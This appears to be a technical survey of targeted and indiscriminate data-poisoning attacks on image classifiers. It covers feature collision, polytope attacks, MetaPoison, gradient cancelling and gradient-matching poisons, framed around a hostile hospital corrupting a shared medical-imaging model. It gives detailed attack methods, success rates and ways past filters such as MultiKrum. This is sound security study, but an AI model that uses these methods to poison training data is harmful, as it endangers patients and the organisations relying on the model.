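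In Zhu's experiment, the attacker used 18 stand-in networks and placed five altered pictures of ships among 500 fine-tuning pictures. The goal was to make a victim network with a frozen feature extractor label a particular picture of a frog as a ship. The convex polytope attack succeeded about half the time or more against most of the victim networks, while feature collision with the same stand-ins never succeeded more than half the time.

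However, once the target is just inside the polytope, moving it further in does not improve the objective. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, found that the target tends to stay near the edge, where a small difference between networks can put it outside again. They fixed every weight at 1/k, so that the average of the poisons' features has to match the target's, which puts the target at the centre. Fixing the weights also removes the slowest part of the calculation, and cut the time to make five poisons from 1,002 minutes to 47. When they tried nine other sets of fixed weights, the more even sets generally worked better, which supports their explanation that centring the target matters.

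Averaging probably also helps because the poisons' errors partly cancel. In a network the attacker hasn't seen, each poison's features will miss their intended position. If those errors were independent, the average of five poisons would be off by less than half as much as a typical single one. They are unlikely to be fully independent, but more poisons did help. On victims with frozen extractors, attacks with three poisons among 500 examples succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 43% for five and 58% for ten, while the victims' ordinary accuracy stayed at about 92%.

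Aghakhani and colleagues state that their attacker doesn't know the fine-tuning set but does know the pre-training pictures and trains the stand-ins on them. When the stand-ins shared no training pictures with the victim's network, success fell to between 20% and 25%. The need for shared pictures doesn't affect an attacker who has downloaded the victim's checkpoint. If the hospitals freeze the extractor, the hostile hospital already has the exact network and needs no stand-ins.

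### When the extractor trains too

Training the whole network weakens these attacks, because the network can then change the features. When Shafahi and colleagues added one poison frog to the training data of a fully trainable network, the decision boundary hardly moved. Instead, the early layers changed so that the poison's features were back among those of the other frogs, while the target aeroplane stayed among the aeroplanes.

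They overcame this with about 50 poisons made from varied base pictures, each blended with a faint copy of the target. The network couldn't easily separate the target from so many different pictures containing it, so it moved the target towards the poisons' class. About 60% of these attacks made the network label a bird as a dog.

Zhu reached a similar conclusion using stand-in models. Poisons that surrounded the target only in the final features almost never worked after full fine-tuning. Poisons that surrounded it at several depths succeeded more than 60% of the time against victims whose architecture was among the stand-ins, but GoogLeNet, which differed more from them, remained difficult to attack. This fits Ban and Dong's measurements, in which the early layers changed least. With the same multi-depth approach, the best version of Bullseye Polytope beat convex polytope by 27 percentage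 points on average.

In most of these experiments, the fine-tuning data closely resembled the pre-training data. Shafahi and colleagues fine-tuned their network on its pre-training dataset, and Zhu held back 2,000 pictures from the pre-training dataset for fine-tuning and for the attack. The hospitals' network would have learned from photographs and would have to change more to read scans. Aghakhani and colleagues tested a somewhat larger change by fine-tuning networks pre-trained on CIFAR-10 to recognise individual cars photographed from many angles. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 51% of cases and convex polytope in 34%, so a new source of pictures doesn't necessarily defeat the attack. However, CIFAR-10 already includes cars, and the move from photographs to chest scans is much larger.

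### An attacker who can rehearse the training

The most efficient published result for full fine-tuning comes from Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*. They returned to the two-level problem, in which the attacker chooses poisons and the victim then trains on them, and approximated the victim's training with two steps:

$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(D\cup P;\theta_0),\qquad\theta_2=\theta_1-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(D\cup P;\theta_1)$$

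Here α is the learning rate. The attacker measures how strongly the network at θ₂ favours the false label for the target, works backwards through both steps to find how each poison affected that result, and edits the poisons accordingly. Poisons tuned to a single moment in training would fail at others, so the attacker repeats the calculation from many stages of training and averages the results.

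Huang and colleagues repeated Shafahi and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment as closely as they could, using MetaPoison. About 25 poisons among 50,000 training examples (0.05%) were enough for every attack to succeed. Feature collision needed more poisons and succeeded less often, and it failed without the faint copies of the target, which MetaPoison did not need. MetaPoison's poisons changed the weights during fine-tuning so that the target moved across the decision boundary, and they did not collide with the target in feature space.

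This attacker had the private data, D, as well as the checkpoint. D appears in both steps of the calculation, and the published algorithm takes the full set of training images and labels as an input. The attacker also used exactly the starting weights that the victim fine-tuned. Huang and colleagues also poisoned models trained from scratch with other architectures, learning rates and batch sizes, and models trained by a commercial Google service, where at least 15% of attacks succeeded with 0.5% of the data poisoned. In all those tests, the victims' clean images came from the dataset that the attacker had used to make the poisons. An attacker could replace D with auxiliary data, but the experiment doesn't show how often the attack would then succeed.

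### The same attacks under equal conditions

The original experiments often used different victim networks, training procedures and limits on how much the attacker could alter a picture, so their success rates are hard to compare. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) reproduced earlier results and then changed one condition at a time. Feature collision succeeded in 92% of trials with full fine-tuning, in a setting close to the original, and convex polytope succeeded in 88% with a frozen extractor. When the networks' pre-training included routine normalisation and random cropping and flipping of the pictures, the rates fell to 42% and 37%.

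Some of the original poisons were also visibly distorted. When changes to each pixel were limited to 8 brightness levels out of 255, feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 7%. That problem seems specific to the harder setting, since Shafahi and colleagues' attack on the frozen dog-and-fish network still succeeded 100% of the time with changes of at most 2 levels.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also argue that the attacks may be weaker when the fine-tuning data are separate from the pre-training data, because feature collision then succeeded only 16% of the time. This is hard to conclude from their results, because the test also replaced the original small network with a ResNet-18, and that change alone had already reduced feature collision's success rate to 4%. The success rate of convex polytope, which they had run on a ResNet-18 from the start, rose to 100% when the data were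 separate.

Their standard benchmark suits the hospitals' problem better. The victim freezes an extractor pre-trained on CIFAR-100 and trains a new head on 2,500 pictures from CIFAR-10, of which 25 (1%) are poisons. The 8-level limit applies, and they chose targets and base pictures at random. A second version pre-trains on half the classes of TinyImageNet and fine-tunes on the other half. The table gives the share of targets that received the label the attacker wanted.

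| Attack | CIFAR-10, extractor known | CIFAR-10, extractor unknown | TinyImageNet, extractor known | TinyImageNet, extractor unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 49% | 2% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 14% | 1% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 100% | 10.5% |

None of the three objectives uses the victim's other training pictures, so the columns for a known extractor show what an attacker can do without seeing the fine-tuning data. However, the poisons replaced pictures from the victim's own set, and an outsider would have to start from similar pictures found elsewhere. With that reservation, Bullseye Polytope's results of 85% and 100% are the strongest evidence that a public checkpoint is enough to change a chosen prediction when the victim trains only the head.

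The difference between 85% and 8.5% roughly measures how much knowing the checkpoint helps. It somewhat overstates the advantage, because the attacker who didn't know the extractor had only one stand-in for it. In another test with 50 poisons, making the poisons on several networks raised success against unknown extractors from 7% to 19.5% for feature collision and from 8% to 22% for convex polytope. Against the known extractor, feature collision's success fell from 23% to 17%, probably because the poisons no longer fitted that network as closely.

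The hospitals can't assume these percentages hold for a larger pool of scans. In their reproductions of the original settings, Schwarzschild and colleagues enlarged the training set from 500 pictures to 50,000 while keeping the poisoning rate at 1%. Convex polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while feature collision's rose from 46% to 78%.

### Which picture the attacker chooses

An average success rate can hide large differences between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested gradient matching on 900 combinations of an aeroplane picture and a false label. This attack designs the poisons so that training on them pushes the weights in the direction that would mislabel the target. The networks were trained from scratch, and the attacker knew the clean data. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the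 combinations succeeded in every trial, while 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of trials.

Xu and colleagues predicted which targets would be difficult to attack by training networks on clean data many times and recording how often they labelled each picture correctly during training. Attacks succeeded 47% of the time on aeroplanes that the networks nearly always got right, and 94% of the time on those they got wrong most often. The second figure may include some attacks that needed no poison, since the clean network already gave the false label in about an eighth of all the combinations they tested.

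They avoided that problem in their test with a frozen extractor, where they used only targets that every clean run finally classified correctly.

| Attack on a frozen extractor | Hardest targets | Easiest targets |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 1.2% | 28.4% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 49.8% | 94.7% |

They deliberately chose targets from the extremes of the dataset, so results for most pictures should fall between these columns. The prediction also failed on TinyImageNet, where gradient matching succeeded less often against the supposedly easy targets than against the supposedly hard ones. The differences still matter to an attacker who wants one particular result, such as the hostile hospital, which can't switch to a patient whose scan is easier to misclassify. If the scan shows unmistakable pneumonia, the benchmark's 85% average probably overstates the hospital's chances.

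The attacker also needs the scan itself, or a very similar one. When Schwarzschild and colleagues flipped the target image horizontally after making the poisons, feature collision succeeded 7% of the time and convex polytope 40%. A patient's next scan would differ from the last in position and exposure. Aghakhani and colleagues reduced this problem by matching the poisons to the average features of several photographs of the same car. With five photographs, the attack succeeded on about half of the angles they hadn't used, about 16 percentage points more than with one photograph, without extra poisons. The hostile hospital could try this only if it had several scans of the patient.

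### Hidden data and limited damage

When the feature extractor is frozen, hiding the fine-tuning data does little to protect the victim from a targeted attack. The attacker needs to know the checkpoint and the target, and to add a few correctly labelled examples. The attack can still fail if many clean fine-tuning examples lie close to the target, but the attacker can make the poisons without seeing them.

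The evidence for full fine-tuning is weaker. Feature collision with 50 poisoned examples and the multi-layer polytope attacks also work without the private data, but the tests mainly used fine-tuning data very similar to the pre-training data. MetaPoison's perfect score is not evidence that an attack would work when the attacker can't see the fine-tuning data.

A wrong label could be disastrous for one patient without disrupting the training. In the dog-and-fish experiment, the attack caused an average of about two extra errors on the 1,099 test pictures. The head still fitted the honest examples and only had to move its boundary near one point. To make the software misread 100 of 1,000 future patients by the same method, the hospital would need those patients' scans in advance. At five poisons per patient, it would also have to add 500 examples, some of which might work against each other.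 An attacker who wants to lower accuracy in general can't identify the future patients, and so has to find poisons that damage the head's predictions on scans nobody has taken yet.

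## Lowering accuracy when only the head is trained

An attacker can try to lower overall accuracy by choosing a head that misclassifies many scans, then searching for poisons that make the hospitals' training produce that head. Lu and colleagues tested this approach on frozen feature extractors in 2024. Their attacker has the private training data as well as the public extractor, so their results are for an attacker who knows far more than the hostile hospital does.

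### Cancelling the clean gradient

Training settles where the gradients of all the training examples add up to zero. Let ŵ be the bad head. It gets many honest scans wrong, so their gradients at ŵ add up to a strong push back towards a good head. Gradient cancelling adds poisons whose gradients push equally hard the other way:

$$\sum_{x\in D}\nabla\ell(x;\hat w)\;+\;\sum_{x\in P}\nabla\ell(x;\hat w)\;=\;0$$

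The attacker starts with ordinary pictures and adjusts them until the left-hand side is as close to zero as possible. Training a linear head is a convex problem, so the hospitals will then reach the bad head from any starting point if they train for long enough.

This avoids much of the difficulty of the two-level problem, because the attacker has picked the final weights in advance and can use the public extractor to compute any poison's gradient at those weights. Only the first sum still depends on the private scans.

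To get a bad head, Lu and colleagues trained a head on clean data and then shifted its weights, within a set distance, in a direction that raised the loss. In one experiment, the bad head still classified 53% of test pictures correctly, compared with 90% for the clean head. Even poisons that work perfectly only reproduce the bad head, so its accuracy roughly limits the damage they can do.

### A head with one weight

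Suppose the head has a single weight, w, and each scan has a single feature, x. The label y is +1 for pneumonia and −1 for clear, the score is wx, and the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−ywx)). The private data are 100 scans, all with feature 1 and label +1. The attacker chooses w = −0.1, which gives all these scans a negative score, so the model classifies them as clear.

At this weight, each clean scan has a gradient of about −0.525, and the 100 scans together have a gradient of about −52.5. A poison labelled −1 with feature x has the gradient

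$$\frac{x}{1+e^{0.1x}}$$

Increasing a poison's feature x at first increases its gradient. But the bad head already predicts the poison's label, and its confidence grows with x, so the gradient eventually shrinks. It peaks at about 2.785, when x is about 12.8. Eighteen poisons can therefore contribute at most 50.1, which is too little to cancel the clean gradient. Nineteen can contribute up to 52.9, and they cancel it exactly if each has a feature of about 11.4.

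Suppose no feature may be larger than 1. Each poison then contributes at most about 0.475, and the attacker needs 111 of them. These poisons are practically copies of the honest scans with the opposite label, and the attack works only because they outnumber the honest scans.

The attack works with either label. The gradient depends only on the product of label and feature, so a poison labelled +1 with feature −12.8 has the same effect as one labelled −1 with feature 12.8.

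This illustration includes only one class, with no clear scans among the honest data. It also leaves out the difficulty of working with many features, since with InceptionV3 the poisons would have to cancel 2,048 numbers at once, using features that come from actual pictures.

### The minimum poisoning rate

The number 19 comes from a general rule for how many poisons an attacker needs to make training settle at a given set of weights. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) derives this rule.

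For a two-class linear head, take the cancellation condition and multiply it by ŵ. Each poison then contributes −t/(1 + eᵗ), where t is its score, counted as positive if the head agrees with its label. Whatever the picture, this is never below about −0.2785. If g is the average gradient of the clean examples at ŵ, the poisoning rate ε, relative to the clean examples, must therefore satisfy

$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\tau=\max\left\{\frac{\hat w\cdot g}{0.2785},\;0\right\}$$

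The product ŵ·g measures how fast the clean loss would rise if all the bad head's weights grew in proportion. In the one-weight example, the product is 0.1 × 0.525 = 0.0525, which gives a minimum rate of 18.9%, or 19 poisons per 100 clean scans.

If the poisons' features can take any values, reaching this threshold rate is also enough for the attack to succeed. Lu and colleagues tested this on 200 points with two features each, and their attack lowered accuracy from 100% to 0% once the rate reached the threshold. When the features have to come from real pictures, no attack can succeed below the threshold, and an attack above it may still fail.

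The rule is weaker for more than two classes. It still gives a poisoning rate below which no attacker can reach the chosen head, but the constant is larger, so the proven minimum for ten classes is about four times lower. Lu and colleagues nevertheless used the two-class constant, 0.2785, in all their experiments because it predicted the results better.

An attack can still do damage at a poisoning rate below the threshold, because the threshold is the rate needed to reach one exact set of weights. Lu and colleagues attacked a logistic regression model that read handwritten digits with 92% accuracy. Their target weights were 71 percentage points less accurate, and the formula put the threshold for reaching them at 115%, which means more poisons than clean examples. Poisoning rates of 3% and 10% were too low to reach those weights but still lowered accuracy by 23 and 64 points.

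The threshold also depends on how confident the bad head is. Halving all of a head's weights makes it less confident and easier to reach, but leaves its predictions unchanged because every score keeps its sign and rank. For the digit model, halving the weights cut the threshold from 115% to 54% and raised the accuracy loss caused by 3% poisons to 44 points.

The one-weight example suggests that this advantage depends on extreme features. A head with w = −0.01 misclassifies every scan, just as one with w = −0.1 does. The attacker can produce the first head with two poisons, but only if their features are roughly 100 times as large as a clean scan's. If no feature may exceed 1, the attacker still needs 102 poisons.

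### Following the victim's training

The main alternative to choosing a head in advance is to update the poisons as a simulated victim trains. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) treated poisoning as a game in which the attacker moves first and the victim responds by training. In its method, total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), the attacker changes the poisons slightly in the direction of dL/dP, the derivative that measures how each edit affects the test loss after retraining. The simulated victim then trains for some steps on the clean data and the new poisons, and the attacker computes the derivative again.

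The derivative takes a lot of computation because it includes the inverse of the curvature matrix, which has a row and a column for every weight. Lu and colleagues used conjugate gradients, a procedure that finds the product they need without writing out or inverting the matrix. They also trained a second network to turn ordinary pictures into poisons, so they could improve thousands of poisons together.

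With 3% poisons, TGDA lowered the accuracy of logistic regression on handwritten digits by 2.8 points. This only matched the best older attack, but TGDA took about an hour instead of 19 hours. Gradient cancelling later lowered accuracy by 23 points with the same share of poisons on the same kind of model, so TGDA had caused only a small part of the possible damage. However, the 23-point drop came from poisons without range limits, whereas Lu and colleagues had used TGDA's second network partly to keep the poisons looking like ordinary digits. Clipping the gradient-cancelling poisons to the range of the clean data reduced the drop to 11 points.

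### From poisoned features to pictures

When the feature extractor is frozen, the head is trained only on the features it outputs. Lu and colleagues therefore tried splitting gradient cancelling into stages. They chose a head with low accuracy, computed feature vectors that would cancel the clean gradient at that head, and then searched for images that the extractor maps to those vectors.

The first two stages worked almost perfectly. On one task, inserting 3% poisons directly as features lowered accuracy by 36.61 points, close to the 36.71-point drop from the bad head itself. The poisoned features were also close to the normal range. But a contributor to a shared dataset submits images rather than features, and Lu and colleagues had much more trouble finding suitable images.

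They tried two ways of making pictures with the poisoned features. The first, decoder inversion, trains another network, the decoder, to turn the extractor's features back into a picture. A plain decoder produced poor pictures, so they also gave it the extractor's intermediate results for an ordinary picture. The pictures then looked normal, but they depended so heavily on the ordinary picture that their features were still far from the poisoned ones.

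Feature matching adjusts each picture directly. It uses the feature-collision objective of Shafahi and colleagues, but replaces the target's features with a poisoned feature vector, q. For each q, Lu and colleagues used the clean training picture with the closest features as the base, and gave the poison that picture's label. They tested a strict version and looser versions, in which a smaller β let the poison look less like its base.

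Small changes to a picture can alter its features a great deal, so they were surprised that feature vectors so close to normal were so hard to reproduce. One likely reason is that no picture has exactly those features. Gradient cancelling computes q without any guarantee that a matching picture exists, whereas a targeted attack takes its target features from a real scan, so at least one picture has them.

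### Results with and without limits

Lu and colleagues tested all four attacks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 clean training pictures in ten classes. In the "same dataset" experiment, the victim used a ResNet-18 extractor pre-trained on the same pictures without their labels, and a head trained only on clean pictures had an accuracy of 89.71%. In the "new dataset" experiment, the extractor was a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet, and the clean head's accuracy was 93.03%. After each attack, they trained a new head on the clean pictures and the poisons together.

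The attacks "with limits" kept pixel values within the range of the clean pictures and penalised each poison's difference from its starting picture. The table gives the fall in accuracy in percentage points. Poisoning rates are relative to the number of clean examples, so 3% means 1,500 poisons and 100% means 50,000.

| Attack | Same, 3% | Same, 10% | Same, 100% | New, 3% | New, 10% | New, 100% |
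|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cancelling, no limits | 29.54 | 36.06 | 36.56 | 39.35 | 40.19 | 43.55 |
| TGDA, no limits | 4.28 | 5.45 | 19.33 | 5.19 | 6.06 | 20.10 |
| Gradient cancelling, with limits | 2.50 | 2.66 | 14.38 | 4.40 | 5.59 | 16.98 |
| TGDA, with limits | 2.19 | 2.26 | 11.05 | 3.32 | 3.59 | 13.06 |
| Decoder inversion | 4.22 | 5.10 | 17.46 | 5.11 | 6.07 | 18.97 |
| Feature matching, strict | 6.30 | 7.38 | 20.54 | 21.53 | 27.99 | 42.34 |
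| Feature matching, looser | 12.44 | 13.15 | 24.57 | 33.45 | 35.29 | 43.40 |
| Feature matching, loosest | 14.37 | 15.42 | 26.52 | – | – | – |

Without limits, gradient cancelling nearly reproduced the bad heads, which were 36.56 and 43.64 points less accurate than the clean ones. But at a poisoning rate of 3%, the poisons' values were about 100 times as large as a normal picture's in the first experiment and 290 times as large in the second. The pictures were meaningless noise, so it makes little sense to call their labels correct. Lu and colleagues argue that the result still matters because many organisations don't screen their data. However, an ordinary image file can't store such values, so the victim would also have to accept raw numbers from contributors.

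With limits, the same attack lowered accuracy by 2.50 and 4.40 points. The hospitals might not notice a loss of that size, and their software would remain usable.

A minority of abnormal pictures caused most of the damage that makes feature matching appear much better on the new dataset. Of the 1,500 poisons in the strict version, 181 had values well outside the normal range. When Lu and colleagues removed them, the drop in accuracy shrank from 21.53 points to 7.21. In the looser version, they removed 274 poisons, and the drop shrank from 33.45 points to 6.65. The attacker designed the poisons to cancel the clean gradient together, so removing some also left the rest less able to cancel it.

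In the same-dataset experiment, the strict version's poisons stayed roughly within the normal range, while people could easily spot the looser version's. So 6.30 and 7.21 points are the most relevant figures for someone contributing ordinary-looking pictures. Feature matching did more damage than the other attacks with limits, but it didn't come close to reproducing the bad head.

Lu and colleagues also altered every training picture with error-minimising noise, one method for making unlearnable examples. With a frozen extractor, accuracy fell by only 7.55 points in the first experiment and 7.88 in the second. It fell by 26 and 29 points when they started from the same extractors but trained all the weights, so freezing the extractor protected the victim from much of the damage.

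### Other extractors and medical images

Every attack in the table did more damage on the new dataset than on the same dataset. Lu and colleagues suggest that heads are easier to poison when the extractor learned from different pictures. The two experiments also used different networks, pre-training methods and numbers of features (512 and 2,048), so the change of dataset may not be the only cause.

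They repeated the new-dataset experiment with other extractors and tasks, again with 3% poisons. The last three columns give the fall in accuracy in percentage points, and the final column excludes abnormal poisons.

| Extractor and new task | Clean accuracy | Gradient cancelling, no limits | Gradient cancelling, with limits | Feature matching, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 93.03% | 39.35 | 4.40 | 7.21 |
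| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 98.90% | 40.12 | 4.28 | 6.33 |
| CLIP image network, CIFAR-10 | 92.30% | 41.20 | 4.39 | 7.05 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 79.90% | 36.78 | 3.29 | 6.69 |
| ResNet-50, PatchCamelyon | 79.12% | 49.05 | 11.03 | 15.33 |

The results on CIFAR-10 hardly depended on the extractor, and adding more poisons didn't change them much either. Even with as many poisons as clean images, feature matching without abnormal poisons lowered the vision transformer's accuracy by 19 points, to about 80%.

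PatchCamelyon is the closest of these tasks to the hospitals' problem. The head classifies microscope images of lymph-node tissue by whether they contain cancer. The two labels are equally common, so guessing would score 50%. Lu and colleagues trained on 5,000 images and added 150 poisons. Without limits, the attack reduced accuracy to 30%. With limits, accuracy fell to between 64% and 68%, which is probably close enough to guessing to make the hospitals give up on the software.

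Lu and colleagues attribute the larger drops to how much tissue images differ from the photographs in ImageNet. If they are right, the hospitals could see larger drops too, because chest scans also look unlike photographs. But the tissue task also had a tenth of the training examples and only two classes. The 2022 experiments by Lu and colleagues suggest that the number of examples matters. When they enlarged the training set and kept the poisoning rate at 3%, two older attacks on handwritten digits became less effective. A test with 50,000 tissue images would help to separate the effect of the number of examples from that of the type of image.

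### Doing without the private data

Lu and colleagues used the clean training data at nearly every stage. An attacker can't replace that data with the extractor alone, but could try substituting auxiliary data in each use.

| Step | Use of the private data | What an attacker without them needs |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the bad head | Training a clean head and finding how to damage it | Labelled examples of the same task |
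| Cancelling the gradient | Adding up the gradients of all clean examples | Estimates of the average gradient and of the number of clean examples |
| TGDA | Simulating the training and computing the derivative | A stand-in dataset for the whole process |
| Decoder inversion | Training the decoder and supplying ordinary pictures | Similar pictures |
| Feature matching | Searching for pictures with nearby features | A varied collection of similar pictures |

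The bad head is the easiest item to replace, because it doesn't have to match anything the hospitals have. The hostile hospital only needs a head that misreads scans like theirs, and it can look for one using its own patients' scans.

The clean gradient is harder to estimate. Each honest scan's contribution depends on its features and on how wrong the bad head is about it. The hostile hospital can estimate the gradient by averaging over its own scans. A larger sample would reduce the error due to chance, but not the error due to differences in machines and patients. An outsider with no chest scans can't compute this average, but could still attack one patient's scan with feature collision.

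The attacker also has to guess how many clean scans there are, because the poisons must cancel the sum of the clean scans' gradients. In the one-weight example, 19 poisons with a feature of about 11.4 exactly cancel 100 clean scans. If there are really 200, training settles at about w = −0.013, and the head still misreads every scan. With more than about 217, the weight becomes positive and the head reads every scan correctly. The change is so abrupt only because the clean scans are identical, and with varied scans the attack would weaken more gradually. No attacker in the 2024 experiments had to make such estimates, so the experiments don't show how much of the 4 to 15 points of damage would remain if they did.

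A wrong guess about the form of the head may matter too. In 2022, Lu and colleagues made TGDA poisons for one kind of digit classifier and tested them on another. Poisons made for logistic regression lowered a small neural network's accuracy by only 0.12 points, compared with 1.50 for poisons made for that network. However, poisons made for a convolutional network did about as much damage to the other two models as poisons made for those models. These models learned from pixels, and the attacker had the clean data, so the test gives only a rough idea of what would happen if the hospitals chose a two-layer head and the attacker had planned for a single layer.

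## Disrupting fine-tuning of the whole network

Gradient cancelling works on a linear head because training ends at the same weights from any starting point. When the hospitals train every weight, the network may never reach the bad weights where the poisons would hold it. An attacker can instead try to spoil the individual training steps.

The idea comes from distributed training, in which many machines each compute a gradient and a server averages them. In a gradient attack, one machine sends a false gradient, which can make the model useless. The hostile hospital can only send scans. But the training software computes a gradient from each one, so a scan that produced the false gradient would do the same harm.

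### Where data can match false gradients exactly

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that false data can be as harmful as false gradients in convex problems. They studied a form of federated learning in which each participant n trains a local model θₙ on its own data, Dₙ, while a server keeps a shared model, ρ, close to all the local ones. Together they minimise

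$$\sum_n \mathcal{L}_n(\theta_n;D_n)\;+\;\sum_n \lambda\lVert\rho-\theta_n\rVert^2$$

In each round, every participant reports 2λ(ρ − θₙ), the gradient of its own penalty term.

The theorem assumes convex losses and a constant learning rate. It also assumes that a participant who supplies enough honest data will get a local model as close as they like to the one that generated the data. This last assumption holds for linear and logistic regression. Under these conditions, if an attacker can steer the shared model to any given target model by sending gradients that settle to a fixed value, then some dataset brings the shared model as close to that target as the attacker likes, and the converse also holds.

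The proof replaces the false gradients with a false local model. Once the false gradients have converged to a value g, the attacker could produce the same gradient by always reporting the local model θ = ρ − g/(2λ), with ρ set to the target. The attacker can make the system learn that local model by inventing enough examples and labelling them as that model would.

The theorem does not bound how much data this takes. For linear regression, Farhadkhani and colleagues showed that a single example is enough, but its size grows with the number of participants, and they warn that basic outlier checks could catch it. If the attacker can only use examples of ordinary size, the number needed grows with the square of the number of participants.

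The theorem also guarantees only that a harmful dataset exists, not that the attacker can find it. The value of g must balance the honest participants' gradients at the target, so it depends on their data. Someone who takes part in training can estimate those gradients from changes in the shared model, but a hospital that only submits scans can't.

Deep networks don't meet the theorem's conditions. Swapping two neurons changes the weights but not the network's predictions, so no amount of data can determine a unique set of weights. The theory essentially covers a linear head on a frozen feature extractor, but the attacker then needs images that produce the calculated features. Lu and colleagues' attack lost most of its effectiveness at that step.

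### Searching for pictures with a harmful gradient

Bouaziz and colleagues tested whether data can imitate gradient attacks on neural networks. They used gradient inversion, a technique from privacy research in which a snooper who has seen the gradient of someone's private picture adjusts an arbitrary image until it produces the same gradient. This can recover the picture. Bouaziz and colleagues ran the same search, but tried to match harmful gradients that no real picture had produced.

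The search may have no exact solution, in which case the attacker has to use the closest match. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, while the convolutional network had 1.6 million weights, so one picture can produce only a tiny part of the possible gradients.

At every training step, their attacker reads the current weights and computes gradients on a batch of auxiliary data. Let gₐ be the average of these gradients, g_p the average gradient of the poisons, and ḡ the average over both groups, with the poisons weighted by their share of the batch. The attacker then adjusts the poisons towards one of three goals.

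| Attack | Intended effect on training | Quantity the attacker minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | The step goes backwards and raises the loss | cos(ḡ, gₐ) |
| Orthogonal gradient | The step goes sideways and training stalls | cos²(ḡ, gₐ) |
| Little is enough | The step drifts away from the honest one | ‖g_p − (gₐ − zσ)‖² |

In the last row, σ contains the standard deviation of each gradient coordinate across the auxiliary examples, and z sets the size of the shift. The attacker chooses the z that changes the victim's combined gradient the most.

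### How strong the poisons must be

Suppose that poisons make up a share α of the batch, and let g be the average gradient of the clean examples. The poisons cancel the step completely when

$$(1-\alpha)\,g+\alpha\,g_p=0\qquad\text{so}\qquad g_p=-\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,g$$

If poisons make up 1% of the data (α = 0.01), their average gradient has to be −99g to cancel the clean gradient g. The multiple falls to 19 at 5%, 9 at 10% and 4 at 20%. Reversing the step, so that the loss rises as fast as it would have fallen, requires an average poison gradient of −199g at 1%.

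To stall training by making the combined gradient orthogonal to g, the component of g_p along g must be exactly −99g, the same as for cancelling the step. Any component perpendicular to g makes g_p larger still.

A factor of 99 is less extreme than it sounds, because the honest gradients partly cancel in their average, g. If 10,000 honest gradients each had length 1 and were all at right angles to one another, their average would have length 0.01, so each one would be 100 times as long as the average. Honest gradients usually point in more similar directions than this at the start of training, when most examples require similar changes to the network. This makes g longer and harder to cancel, but g tends to shrink as the network fits the data.

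In practice, poisons often have unusually long gradients. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025), which proposes a defence, describes these gradients as outliers, much longer than those of clean examples. This makes the poisons easier to detect, and clipping, which caps the length of each gradient, would limit the poisons' effect.

"Little is enough" only requires the poisons to shift the combined gradient, not to point against g. If the victim takes a plain average, the shift has length αz‖σ‖, which grows with z, so the attack works best with the largest gradient the attacker allows in the search. A small z is better only against a victim who discards unusual gradients.

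### A rule for discarding unusual gradients

MultiKrum, a rule of that kind, takes n gradients and a tolerance f, the largest share of hostile gradients it should withstand. It scores each gradient by summing the squared distances to its n(1 − f) − 2 nearest neighbours, then averages the n(1 − f) − 2 gradients with the lowest scores. With 100 gradients and a tolerance of 10%, it keeps 88 and discards 12.

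A poison with a gradient near −99g is usually far from the others and gets a high score. The attack in "Little is enough" is designed to keep poisoned gradients within the normal spread. When honest gradients vary a lot, a poison whose gradient differs modestly from their average in every coordinate may be no further from its neighbours than an honest example. But the poisons all shift the average in the same direction, so their effects add up.

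### Results on CIFAR-10

Bouaziz and colleagues trained their networks for 50 epochs and ran each experiment four times. When the attacker could send false gradients directly and the victim averaged the gradients, all three attacks reduced accuracy to about 10%, the level of guessing, even when only 1% of the gradients were false. The result was the same with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam.

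Poisoned pictures were less reliable. Every poison was a valid image with ordinary pixel values. Under SGD, with 1% poisons made for "little is enough", three of the four runs diverged. At the same rate, gradient ascent and orthogonal gradients at most slowed the training slightly. This is probably because the two weaker attacks use the cosine, which depends on the gradient's direction but not its length, while the objective of "little is enough" under plain averaging is best met by a very long gradient.

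Training with Adam slowed down but didn't fail. The table gives the network's best accuracy on the validation images and the epoch in which it reached that accuracy.

| Share of poisons | Gradient ascent | Orthogonal gradient | Little is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% (epoch 4) | 67.1% (epoch 4) | 67.1% (epoch 4) |
| 1% | 66.4% (5) | 66.4% (5) | 66.3% (6) |
| 5% | 66.5% (7) | 65.3% (7) | 66.3% (7) |
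| 10% | 63.6% (19) | 63.9% (14) | 65.7% (10) |
| 20% | 61.2% (34) | 62.5% (17) | 62.1% (22) |

At 20% poisoning, gradient ascent added 30 epochs to the victim's training but lowered accuracy by only 6 percentage points. Bouaziz and colleagues explain that Adam rescales the combined gradient, so a huge gradient can't cause a huge step. That can't be the whole explanation, because false gradients sent directly still ruined training under Adam. The poisoned images evidently didn't reproduce the harmful gradients closely enough.

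They also tested MultiKrum with a tolerance of 10%, under SGD. With 5% poisons, the "little is enough" attack got past MultiKrum and drastically reduced accuracy. The next table gives the share of poisons that MultiKrum kept.

| Share of poisons | Gradient ascent | Orthogonal gradient | Little is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| 5% | 0.02% | 0.03% | 91% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 18% | 97% |
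| 20% | 91% | 85% | 87% |

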